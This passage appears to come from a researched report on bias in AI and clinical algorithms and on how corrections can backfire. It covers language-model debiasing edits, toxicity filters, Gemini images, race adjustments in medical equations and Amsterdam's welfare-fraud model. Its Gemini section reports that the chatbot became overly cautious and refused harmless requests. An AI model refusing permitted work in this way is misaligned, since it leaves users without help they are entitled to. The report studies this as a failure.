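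Overall, the targeted score fell in 78 of the 160 runs, or 49%. This may overstate how often the corrections worked, because a fall counted as a success even if it took the score below 50, where the model prefers the opposite of the stereotype. BiasEdit also had an advantage because the researchers trained it on StereoSet items.

The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of runs. The scores for the three biases that a run did not target got significantly worse in 31.5% of 480 checks. When Chand and colleagues targeted race, for example, the combined score fell by an average of 1.7 points for race and 3.2 points for profession. Some corrections also reduced biases that they did not target.

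A lower combined score can mean more bias, less coherence or both, so the 31.5% is not the share of cases in which bias rose. Average coherence fell in seven of the ten models. The average stereotype score rose in three, one of which also became less coherent. The researchers suggest that models store ideas about gender, race, religion and work in overlapping ways, so changing one disturbs the others.

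The study compares each model with and without a correction, so it shows that the corrections caused these changes. The size of the harm is harder to judge. Only 78 items concern religion, so a single item moves that score by more than a point, and critics have questioned whether all the items measure harmful stereotypes. The four corrections are quick fixes to finished models, unlike the long post-training that companies give their chatbots, so the results do not show how often that training backfires.

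### Toxic-language filters and dialect

Websites use filters to find abusive posts, many of which attack minorities. But some filters also flag harmless posts by members of those minorities. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues trained a filter on tweets that people had labelled toxic or harmless. It flagged 16.8% of the harmless tweets in African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans.

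The labels were a likely source of the error. The people who labelled the tweets saw only the text and didn't know who wrote it or why. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rated tweets in African American English as less toxic when the researchers drew attention to the dialect.

They tried several ways to correct the filter. One method trained it to rely less on signs of dialect. Others trained it on only a third of the tweets, chosen by how hard they were for a model to classify. The researchers also tried changing some of the labels, using the language model GPT-3 to rewrite tweets from African American English into the English more typical of white Americans. If a tweet was labeled toxic but a filter classified the rewritten version as harmless, they changed the label to harmless. GPT-3 turned one such tweet into "Retweet if you like this!" by replacing a swear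 word. In total, the researchers changed 954 labels this way, or 12% of the toxic labels on tweets in the dialect.

The researchers also ran each filter on tweets by people who had stated their race.

| Filter | Harmless tweets in African American English flagged | All tweets by African American authors flagged | All tweets by white authors flagged | Ratio of Black to white authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
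| No correction | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Trained to rely less on dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Trained on hard examples | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Trained on easy examples | 19.5% | 16.3% | 8.5% | 1.94 |
| Trained on changed labels | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Changing the labels worked best on both tests. Training on hard examples reduced false flags in the dialect, but it widened the relative gap between Black and white authors because white authors benefited proportionally more. Training on easy examples made both problems worse.

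Another correction trained the filter to rely less on swear words. False flags on harmless tweets with swear words fell from 64.7% to 43.7%, but false flags on harmless tweets that merely mentioned a minority, for example with the word "Muslim", rose from 10.2% to 14.0%. Accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%.

These comparisons are imperfect because the test tweets carry the same kind of biased labels as the training tweets, and the comparison by race assumes that Black and white users are equally likely to write something toxic. Zhou and colleagues agreed with only 84% of a sample of the changed labels, and they warn against using GPT-3 this way in practice. Still, their results support repairing the labels where possible instead of trying to make a model ignore the errors in them.

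The original false flags are source-data bias because they come from the labels. The same errors can become correction-induced bias if a developer uses such a filter to clean a language model's training text and it removes harmless writing by Black authors.

### Gemini's images of people

The best-known case of a correction going wrong involves Google's image generator. In February 2024, users who asked the Gemini chatbot for pictures of historical groups got people of implausible ethnicities, such as Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from making images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, then published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

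Raghavan wrote that Google wanted Gemini to work well for users worldwide. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, may not want them all to have the same ethnicity. He named two failures. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

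The developer itself identified a correction as the cause of the faulty historical pictures. The cause of the refusals is less clear, since a model can become too cautious for reasons other than an attempt to reduce bias. Raghavan's account contains no error rates, so it does not show how often either failure occurred or how biased the pictures would have been without the tuning.

People can reasonably disagree about showing a range of football players, as they can about Google's change to its search results for "CEO", but a picture that misrepresents a historical army is factually wrong.

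### Harsher judgments of men

Some researchers suspect that efforts to protect women have led chatbots to treat men worse. In *Surprising Gender Biases in GPT* (2024), Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 whether it would be acceptable to use violence against someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The model rated abusing a man as more acceptable than abusing a woman, but showed no such difference for torture. The bias disappeared when they asked the model directly to rank moral violations. They warned that efforts at inclusion can lead to unintended discrimination, but did not compare versions of the model with and without such efforts.

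In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. They wrote 1,298 scenarios in which someone describes their own bad behaviour and asks for advice. Some concern partners, such as secretly listening to a partner's recordings, and others concern public or working life, such as taking credit for a colleague's work. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Another model scored the replies.

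| Average difference, men compared with women | Conflicts between partners | Public conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive words per reply | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| Severity of the behaviour, from 1 to 5 | +0.40 | +0.04 |
| Rate of putting all the blame on the writer | +23 points | +6 points |
| Share of the reply that shows empathy for the writer | −9 points | −4 points |

All ten models were harsher on men in the conflicts between partners. But these scenarios change the partner's sex as well as the writer's, so the models may be responding to a female victim as much as to a male wrongdoer. One could also argue that some controlling behaviour is more dangerous when a man does it to a woman. That argument is weaker for the public conflicts, where only the writer's sex changes. The differences there are smaller, and the models rated the behaviour about equally severe.

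The scoring appears fairly reliable. Gemini 3 Pro did the main scoring, and when Si and colleagues used GPT-5.4 instead, the difference went in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Both models had shown the bias, so the researchers also asked three people to compare 200 pairs of replies without knowing the writer's sex. The majority view matched Gemini's scores for 76% to 83% of pairs, depending on the measure.

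To look for a cause, the researchers compared the base version of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with two post-trained versions, one of which reasons at length before it answers.

| How much harsher the model was on men | Before post-training | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners: punitive words | −1.1 | +3.3 | +4.9 |
| Partners: all the blame | +7.5 points | +25.6 points | +38.4 points |
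| Public: punitive words | +3.2 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Public: all the blame | +9.9 points | +12.9 points | +6.7 points |

In conflicts between partners, the bias against men was much stronger after post-training. In public conflicts, it was weaker in three of the four comparisons. The model already blamed men more before post-training, so some of the bias probably came from its initial training text. Reducing bias is only one possible aim of post-training, and the study did not isolate any step meant to reduce bias. A correction may have contributed to the harsher judgments of men, but neither study shows that it did.

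## What have biased data and their corrections done to patients?

Hospitals keep health records on patients after an algorithm scores them, so researchers can compare each score with what the patient needed. These records give some of the best evidence of harm from a biased label. They also help show what happens when designers add a race adjustment to a medical formula or remove one.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

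Many US health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million Americans a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one of the most widely used algorithms for selecting patients for a care programme. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues later revisited the same algorithm in their work on inputs. The 2019 study used scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

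At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm did not use race. It predicted patients' medical costs for the year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill Black patients were.

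All these patients had insurance, so a lack of insurance can't explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to get to appointments or take time off work, that some Black patients distrust the health system, and that some doctors treat Black patients differently. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

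To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The data contain about 100,000 yearly scores, so the top 3% has about 3,000 places, of which about 860 would have gone to someone else.

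A better algorithm would probably not reach 46.5%. The swaps used patients' actual health, which an algorithm has to predict, and they never gave a place to a sicker white patient with a low score. The researchers also trained new models on different labels, which is a more realistic test.

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs that the top 3% account for | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
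|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The selected patients accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, so a health system that mainly wants to save money might prefer to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, but point out that these programmes work mostly by preventing medical crises and increase some other costs.

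Doctors made the final decision for most candidates, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if the programme had chosen the patients predicted to have the most illnesses.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then retrained the model to predict a combination of health and cost, changing only the label and still leaving race out. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

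This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, but weaker evidence of how much patients suffered, because the study counted illnesses and places in the programme and didn't measure how many deaths or hospital stays a place would have prevented. The 84% also comes from a test of the new version rather than from hospitals that had adopted it.

Obermeyer returned to the subject in *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a KFF podcast episode about how far the industry has come since the study. Runquist (2026) warns in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* that health systems are adopting AI faster than the governance they need to detect unequal treatment, while US federal requirements are narrowing.

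### Removing race from cancer models

The cost algorithm was repaired without including race, but leaving race out of other models can hide an important difference. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, the family history study mentioned earlier, compared two models that predict colorectal cancer over ten years. The data came from 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the south-eastern United States, most of whom joined the study through community health centres.

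| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 53,805 | 24,031 |
| Reported a family history of colorectal cancer | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Did not know their family history | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within ten years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds ratio for family history | 0.98 | 1.74 |

White participants who reported a family history had 74% higher odds of cancer than those who did not (odds ratio 1.74). Among Black participants, reporting a family history made no detectable difference to the odds.

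Because the model omitted race, it gave family history the same weight for everyone, an odds ratio of 1.26, which was too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. It also assigned the same risk to comparable Black and white participants with no reported family history, although the Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer. Overall, the model underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants.

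The second model used race and let the weight of family history differ between the groups, which raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. Black people made up 69.1% of the sample and, judging by the rates in the table, about 72% of those who developed cancer. Their share of the higher-risk half was therefore too low in the model without race and slightly higher than their share of the cancers in the model with race.

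AUC, the ranking measure from the heart-disease study, rose only slightly, from 0.606 to 0.613 overall and from 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants. Neither model ranks people well. Adding race mainly corrected the level of risk predicted for each group and did little to identify who within a group would get cancer.

The researchers attribute much of the problem to poor records. Some patients don't know which relatives had cancer, and some clinicians don't ask, so "no family history" can mean that nobody found out. But missing reports alone would explain little of the difference between the odds ratios. If Black participants really had a family history as often as white participants, 8.4% of the time, and the gap in the data came only from missing reports, about 3% of the Black participants without a reported history would have had one. That would lower the odds ratio only from 1.74 to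 about 1.71.

Mistaken reports of cancer in the family could weaken the link further. The researchers acknowledge that unequal access to screening and other causes of cancer may also matter. Their results held when they adjusted for income, education and insurance. Including race improved the predictions whatever the reason, but better family-history records might not remove the need for it.

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, found more mixed results. They studied 4,230 patients in Southern California who had undergone surgery for colorectal cancer, and predicted whose cancer would return within three years. They flagged anyone with a predicted risk of at least 5%, a low threshold because missing a recurrence is much worse than doing an unnecessary test.

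| | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False positive rate, without race | False positive rate, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| All | 7.2% | 7.3% | 68.2% | 69.9% |

Adding race reduced missed recurrences in every minority group and more than doubled them among white patients, so the total barely changed. The numbers are small. About 120 of the Hispanic patients had a recurrence, so the fall in the share missed, from 12.0% to 9.2%, amounts to three or four people.

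Khor and colleagues conclude that leaving out race may lead to worse care for minorities, but their results support this only in part. They calculated each model's net benefit, which weighs the recurrences it detects against its false alarms. Including race raised the net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients but lowered it for Black and white patients.

### One change with opposite effects

Removing race from the calculation behind a medical test, such as a lung test, can both help and harm members of the same group, depending on what doctors use the result for. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces the race adjustment in modern lung tests to a 1974 study of asbestos workers. That study found a 13% difference in lung function between Black and white workers but did not properly account for their living conditions.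 Manufacturers then built a version of this difference into testing equipment worldwide. The equipment used a lower normal range for Black people, so a low reading could pass as normal.

In 2023, the American and European lung societies endorsed lung function equations that leave out race. These equations rate the same reading as worse for a Black patient than equations that include race, which can lead to earlier diagnosis. By one estimate, the change would also double the number of Black adults who qualify for compensation for lung damage and reduce the number of white adults who qualify by a quarter.

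But a worse reading can also count against a patient. When researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, switching to the new equations lowered referrals of Black patients for lung-cancer surgery from 79% to 53%. The change could also disqualify more Black applicants from jobs such as firefighting. These findings come from models and hypothetical cases, so they show only possible effects of the new equations.

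Horsfall and colleagues cite a 2024 review by a US government agency, which concluded that the benefits and risks of removing race depend heavily on the clinical setting. Runquist gives hospital leaders criteria for deciding when to keep race or ancestry in a model.

### The race coefficient in kidney tests

An adjustment for race in kidney tests affected patients for more than 20 years. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly usually means injecting a substance and taking several blood samples, so doctors normally estimate it from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A high level suggests that the kidneys are not removing creatinine well.

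The first widely used equation, from 1999, raised the GFR estimate by 21% for Black patients, and a later version raised it by 16%. Mensah (2026) explains in *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment* that Black patients in the original data had more creatinine on average than other patients with the same measured GFR. The developers attributed this to greater muscle mass but had little evidence for it.

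The coefficient was a correction meant to stop the equation from underestimating Black patients' kidney function. But it applied an average from American data to every Black patient, so it made failing kidneys look healthier than they were in patients who had no more creatinine than anyone else with the same kidney function.

The adjustment for Black patients mattered most near a cut-off. In the United States, patients can generally join the waiting list for a kidney transplant when they start dialysis or when their estimated GFR falls to 20. The 16% increase raised a Black patient's unadjusted estimate of 18 to 20.9, so the patient did not qualify on GFR until the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.

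### Giving back waiting time

In 2021, a task force of American kidney specialists and patients recommended an equation for estimating kidney function that does not use race. The US transplant network required it for transplant decisions from July 2022. From January 2023, transplant centres had a year to find Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier under the new equation, and apply to have the lost waiting time credited to them.

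*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) followed this process at Northwestern Medicine, the largest transplant centre in Illinois. The transplant network identified 274 of the centre's patients as candidates for extra time.

| Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received waiting time | 109 |
| Had no suitable old test result on file | 104 |
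| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the waiting list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained a total of 298 years of credit toward their transplant waiting time. The average gain was 2.7 years and the median 1.7, with a range from one month to 21 years. These gains were large compared with the usual wait of three to five years. By July 2024, 27 of the patients had received a kidney.

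Obayemi and colleagues say that the policy undoubtedly saved lives, which is plausible because only about 41% of people on haemodialysis survive for five years. But the study did not compare deaths with and without the extra time. Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving some patients forward makes others wait longer, and the study did not measure the effect on them either.

Researchers also disagree about which equation is more accurate. Obayemi and colleagues say that the coefficient falsely raised Black patients' results, but Khor and colleagues cite studies in which removing it made the equation underestimate kidney function more for Black people than for white people. Both can be true, because the coefficient could make the group's average more accurate while giving many individuals a result that was too high.

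Even if the old equation was more accurate on average, patients whose results were too high could spend extra years waiting for a kidney, which was a serious harm. But the new equation could cause other errors if it rates some Black patients' kidneys as worse than they are.

### Cancer drugs and the new equation

The kidneys clear many cancer drugs from the body. Doctors may reduce the dose or choose another drug for a patient with poor kidney function, so a lower estimate of kidney function can help someone get a transplant but make it harder to get chemotherapy.

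*Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (Costa e Silva, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that applied the dosing rules for ten cancer drugs to 340 Black patients who took part in early drug trials between 1995 and 2010. Removing the race coefficient from the older GFR equation increased the number of patients who would have received a reduced dose or been ineligible by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug.

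The same research group compared how the older and new equations affect eligibility for cisplatin, a common chemotherapy drug that can damage the kidneys. Black patients had 48% higher odds of being ineligible under the new equation than under the older one, and other patients had 27% lower odds.

These changes would be harmful if they denied Black patients a drug they could safely take, or gave other patients one that their kidneys could not handle. The researchers had no direct measurements of kidney function, so they could not tell whether the changes did this or corrected wrong decisions based on the old equation.

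Measuring cystatin C as well as creatinine could make the choice of equation less important. Cystatin C is a blood protein whose level depends less on muscle and race than creatinine's does. In a study of patients with solid tumours, the new equation was wrong by more than 30% for 22.3% of patients when it used creatinine alone, and for 9.8% when it also used cystatin C. Costa e Silva and colleagues suggest testing cystatin C, or measuring GFR directly, for Black patients whose results are close to a cut-off.

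### Who counts as having kidney disease

The new equation also changes who is diagnosed with kidney disease. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation* (Huisman, Vosters and colleagues, 2026) applied both equations to 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. People were counted as having kidney disease if their estimated GFR was below 60 or their urine contained too much of the protein albumin.

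| Origin | GFR below 60, old equation | GFR below 60, new equation | Kidney disease, old equation | Kidney disease, new equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghanaian | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| African Surinamese | 1.3% | 2.3% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan or South Asian Surinamese | 1.2% | 0.8% | 10.3% | 10.1% |

The two equations gave the same result on whether someone had kidney disease for about 99% of people, and the choice of equation barely affected estimates of heart risk. Huisman and colleagues conclude that doctors can use either.

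Mensah thinks this goes too far. Most of the people with kidney disease qualified because of albumin, which the equation does not affect. The participants were also young, averaging 44 years old, so few had a GFR near 60. The new equation lowered the average estimate by about 11 points in both groups of African descent. That makes little difference to someone with a GFR of 100, but it can change the diagnosis of someone with a GFR of 65. An older population might therefore show much less agreement. The study also did not follow people over time, so it can't show which equation better predicts illness.

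### Comparing the harm

The evidence on these tools differs in kind as well as in size.

| Source of the error | Who was at risk | How many | What people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost used as the label for illness | Black patients who were sicker than their scores implied | About 860 of 3,000 places at one hospital, in a simulation | A new label improves later scores, but patients have already missed care |
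| Race left out of the colorectal cancer model | Black people whose risk the model underestimated | About 1,600 of 19,500 places in the higher-risk half of the test data | Designers can add race before anyone uses the model |
| Race coefficient in the kidney equation | Black patients with failing kidneys | 274 candidates for extra waiting time at one centre | 109 regained time, but nine had died |
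| Removal of the kidney coefficient | Possibly Black patients who need cancer drugs | Unknown; the dosing simulation covered 340 patients | Doctors can measure kidney function before treatment |

The cost algorithm probably reached the most people, since health systems used it and others like it on millions of patients. Harm to individuals is most clearly recorded for the kidney coefficient, because transplant centres calculated how much waiting time each patient had lost. Obayemi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 70,000 Black Americans could benefit from the new equation. The evidence that removing race does harm is weaker, because it comes mainly from models that researchers built and from simulated decisions.

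Repairing past harm also depends on old records. At Northwestern, some patients regained waiting time, but almost as many missed out because they lacked an old test result. A hospital that had kept its care-management scores could look for patients the algorithm had passed over, but Obermeyer and colleagues describe only changes to future scores.

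## What happened when Amsterdam corrected its welfare-fraud model?

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to help choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Tests showed that it wrongly flagged too many migrants, so the city reweighted the training data. In a live pilot, the corrected model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. The published evidence doesn't establish that the correction caused this reversal.

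### The aim and the data

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. That year, the Dutch public learned that a national algorithm had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. Amsterdam wanted to avoid a similar scandal. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main goal as protecting people from debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back.

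Investigations also do harm. Officials can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall or visit their homes unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

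The model used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided inputs that might reveal ethnicity, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model scored each application, and those above 0.56 went to the enforcement department.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city admitted these labels were open to subjective interpretation. The sample was also selective, because caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

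### The first test

In May 2022, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Specialists re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the *false positive share*, the fraction of all people in a group who were wrongly flagged. It chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups.

By this measure, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. People with a non-Western nationality were wrongly flagged at almost twice the rate of people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, who showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

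Lighthouse Reports published more detailed figures for the first model.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The second and third rows count the same wrongly flagged people, but the second divides them by the whole group and the third only by those labelled as not worth investigating. Dividing the second row by the third therefore gives the share of each group with that label, which was 40% of the non-Dutch group (17.68/43.88) and 53% of the Dutch group (13.70/25.86). The labelled base rates, meaning the shares labelled "worthy", were about 60% and 47%.

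| Per 1,000 applicants, according to the labels | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Worth investigating, not flagged | 243 | 261 |
| Not worth investigating, flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Not worth investigating, not flagged | 226 | 393 |

It isn't clear which data these figures describe. The high base rates suggest they come from the training and test data, since far fewer applications would normally deserve investigation. But the non-Dutch false positive share is 29% higher than the Dutch one, close to the 30% gap the city found in its test on recent applications.

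### Was the gap real?

If the labels are correct, a larger share of non-Dutch cases than Dutch cases deserved investigation, and the model's flags were wrong less often for non-Dutch applicants (33%) than for Dutch applicants (40%).

Suppose instead that 47% of both groups deserved investigation, and that investigators had wrongly labeled 127 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants "worthy" of it. If the model flagged these people as often as others with that label, about 75 of its apparently correct flags would have been mistakes. In total, it would have wrongly flagged 252 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, compared with 137 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, and 48% of its non-Dutch flags would have been wrong. The bias would be much worse than it appears in the published figures.

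The caseworkers' own errors suggest a third explanation. If they had sent Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing. The recorded base rate for Dutch applicants would then be too low, even if every label was accurate and the two groups of applicants were alike. This would be the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described. It would also fit the results by sex, since caseworkers wrongly flagged more women and the model wrongly flagged more men. But the caseworkers' errors come from later applications than the training data, so this explanation is a guess.

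Equalising the labelled base rates would make the data more accurate in the second and third cases, but less accurate in the first. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, adds that equalising error rates can't reveal which individual labels are wrong. None of the 14 data professionals Weerts interviewed in the Dutch public and semi-public sector used this method.

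### How the city reweighted the data

The standard formula for reweighting gives each combination of group *g* and label *y* the weight

*w*(*g*, *y*) = P(*g*) × P(*y*) / P(*g*, *y*).

The top of the fraction is the share of cases that would have both *g* and *y* if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share. In an invented set of 1,000 investigations, 400 applicants are non-Western and 600 are Western. Investigators labelled 60% of the non-Western applicants and 50% of the Western applicants as worth investigating, or 54% overall.

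| Invented example | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.90 | 216 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 1.15 | 184 |
| Western, worth investigating | 300 | 1.08 | 324 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 0.92 | 276 |

The first weight is 0.4 × 0.54 / 0.24 = 0.90. After weighting, 54% of each group has the "worthy" label, so the model is less likely to associate traits common among non-Western applicants with errors. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions. It corrected only for Western and non-Western nationality, not for the gap between men and women.

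Reweighting doesn't directly equalise the false positive share, but it came close on the earlier data. Western and non-Western applicants were almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and so were Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

Two groups can have the same false positive share but different false positive rates. If the first model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, its false positive rate would have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had the "not worthy" label.

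### What the correction made worse

On the earlier data, the first model's flags were already wrong more often for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch applicants, and reweighting widened this gap in false discovery rates. Narrowing one gap does not always widen another, even when base rates differ, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed.

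Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting also increased that difference. Nationality was not an input, so the new weights could affect migrants only through other inputs, such as past benefits or addresses. Any parents who shared those traits would have been affected too.

This is the best evidence in the case that the correction itself caused bias, because the comparison uses the same data before and after reweighting. But it depends on the same subjective labels as the other results, and retraining a model can shift its errors by chance. The city later told the journalists that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

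### The live pilot

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, but from April to July according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. When it flagged one, an enforcement employee checked whether the case was worth investigating. If it was, a second enforcement employee investigated it, and an employee from another department made the final decision.

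The model flagged more people than the old process, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was also no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
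| First model, earlier data | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Corrected model, earlier data | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, pilot | Dutch | Women |

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low for ordinary applicants. Suppose that half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of ordinary applications did, and that the two sets were otherwise alike. An ordinary application with a score of 0.56 would then have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

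### Did the correction cause the reversal?

The correction gave more weight to Western applicants with errors and less to non-Western ones. This pushed the model in the direction of the later bias, so it may have contributed to the higher rate of wrong flags for Dutch applicants. But something else must also have changed between the test and the pilot, because the same corrected model had been close to parity on the earlier data.

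On the earlier data, the corrected model still wrongly flagged more men than women, so reweighting alone did not turn the bias against women.

The pilot involved different applicants, in a different year, from the earlier test. Specialists' decisions in the pilot also affected people's benefits, whereas in the earlier test they re-examined old applications with nothing at stake. If staff cleared Dutch people and women more readily in the pilot, the model would appear to have wrongly flagged those groups more often.

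The low threshold may also have contributed. If the first model had flagged everyone, it would have wrongly flagged 53% of the Dutch group and 40% of the non-Dutch group, according to the labels. Lowering the threshold far enough would therefore have reversed the gap without any correction. This effect would be weaker in the pilot if few applicants in either group deserved investigation. If only 6% of the Dutch group and 8% of the non-Dutch group did, for example, flagging everyone would wrongly flag 94% and 92%, respectively.

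Chance could also explain part of the gap. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it would be 18.3%, a difference of 3.3 percentage points. Chance alone would typically move that difference by about 1.9 points.

The reported reversal comes from comparing the first model on earlier applications with the corrected model on new ones from the pilot, so both the model and the data changed. To separate the two effects, the city would have needed to run the uncorrected model on the pilot applications too and check the people it flagged. To know whether caseworkers would have done better, it would also have needed to keep the old process running alongside the model. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application at the same time as the model, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced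 the old process and that the city could no longer compare the two.

### Limits of the evidence

European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, but they saw no sign of tampering, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports.

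The city also could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse Reports considers the results substantively the same, but the discrepancies make small differences between groups less reliable.

The city wrote its entry in the Algorithm Register before it had the pilot results. Based on the earlier tests, the entry describes the model as better than staff at choosing cases and fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The register now lists the model as out of use, but the entry still contains both claims.

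### The end of the project

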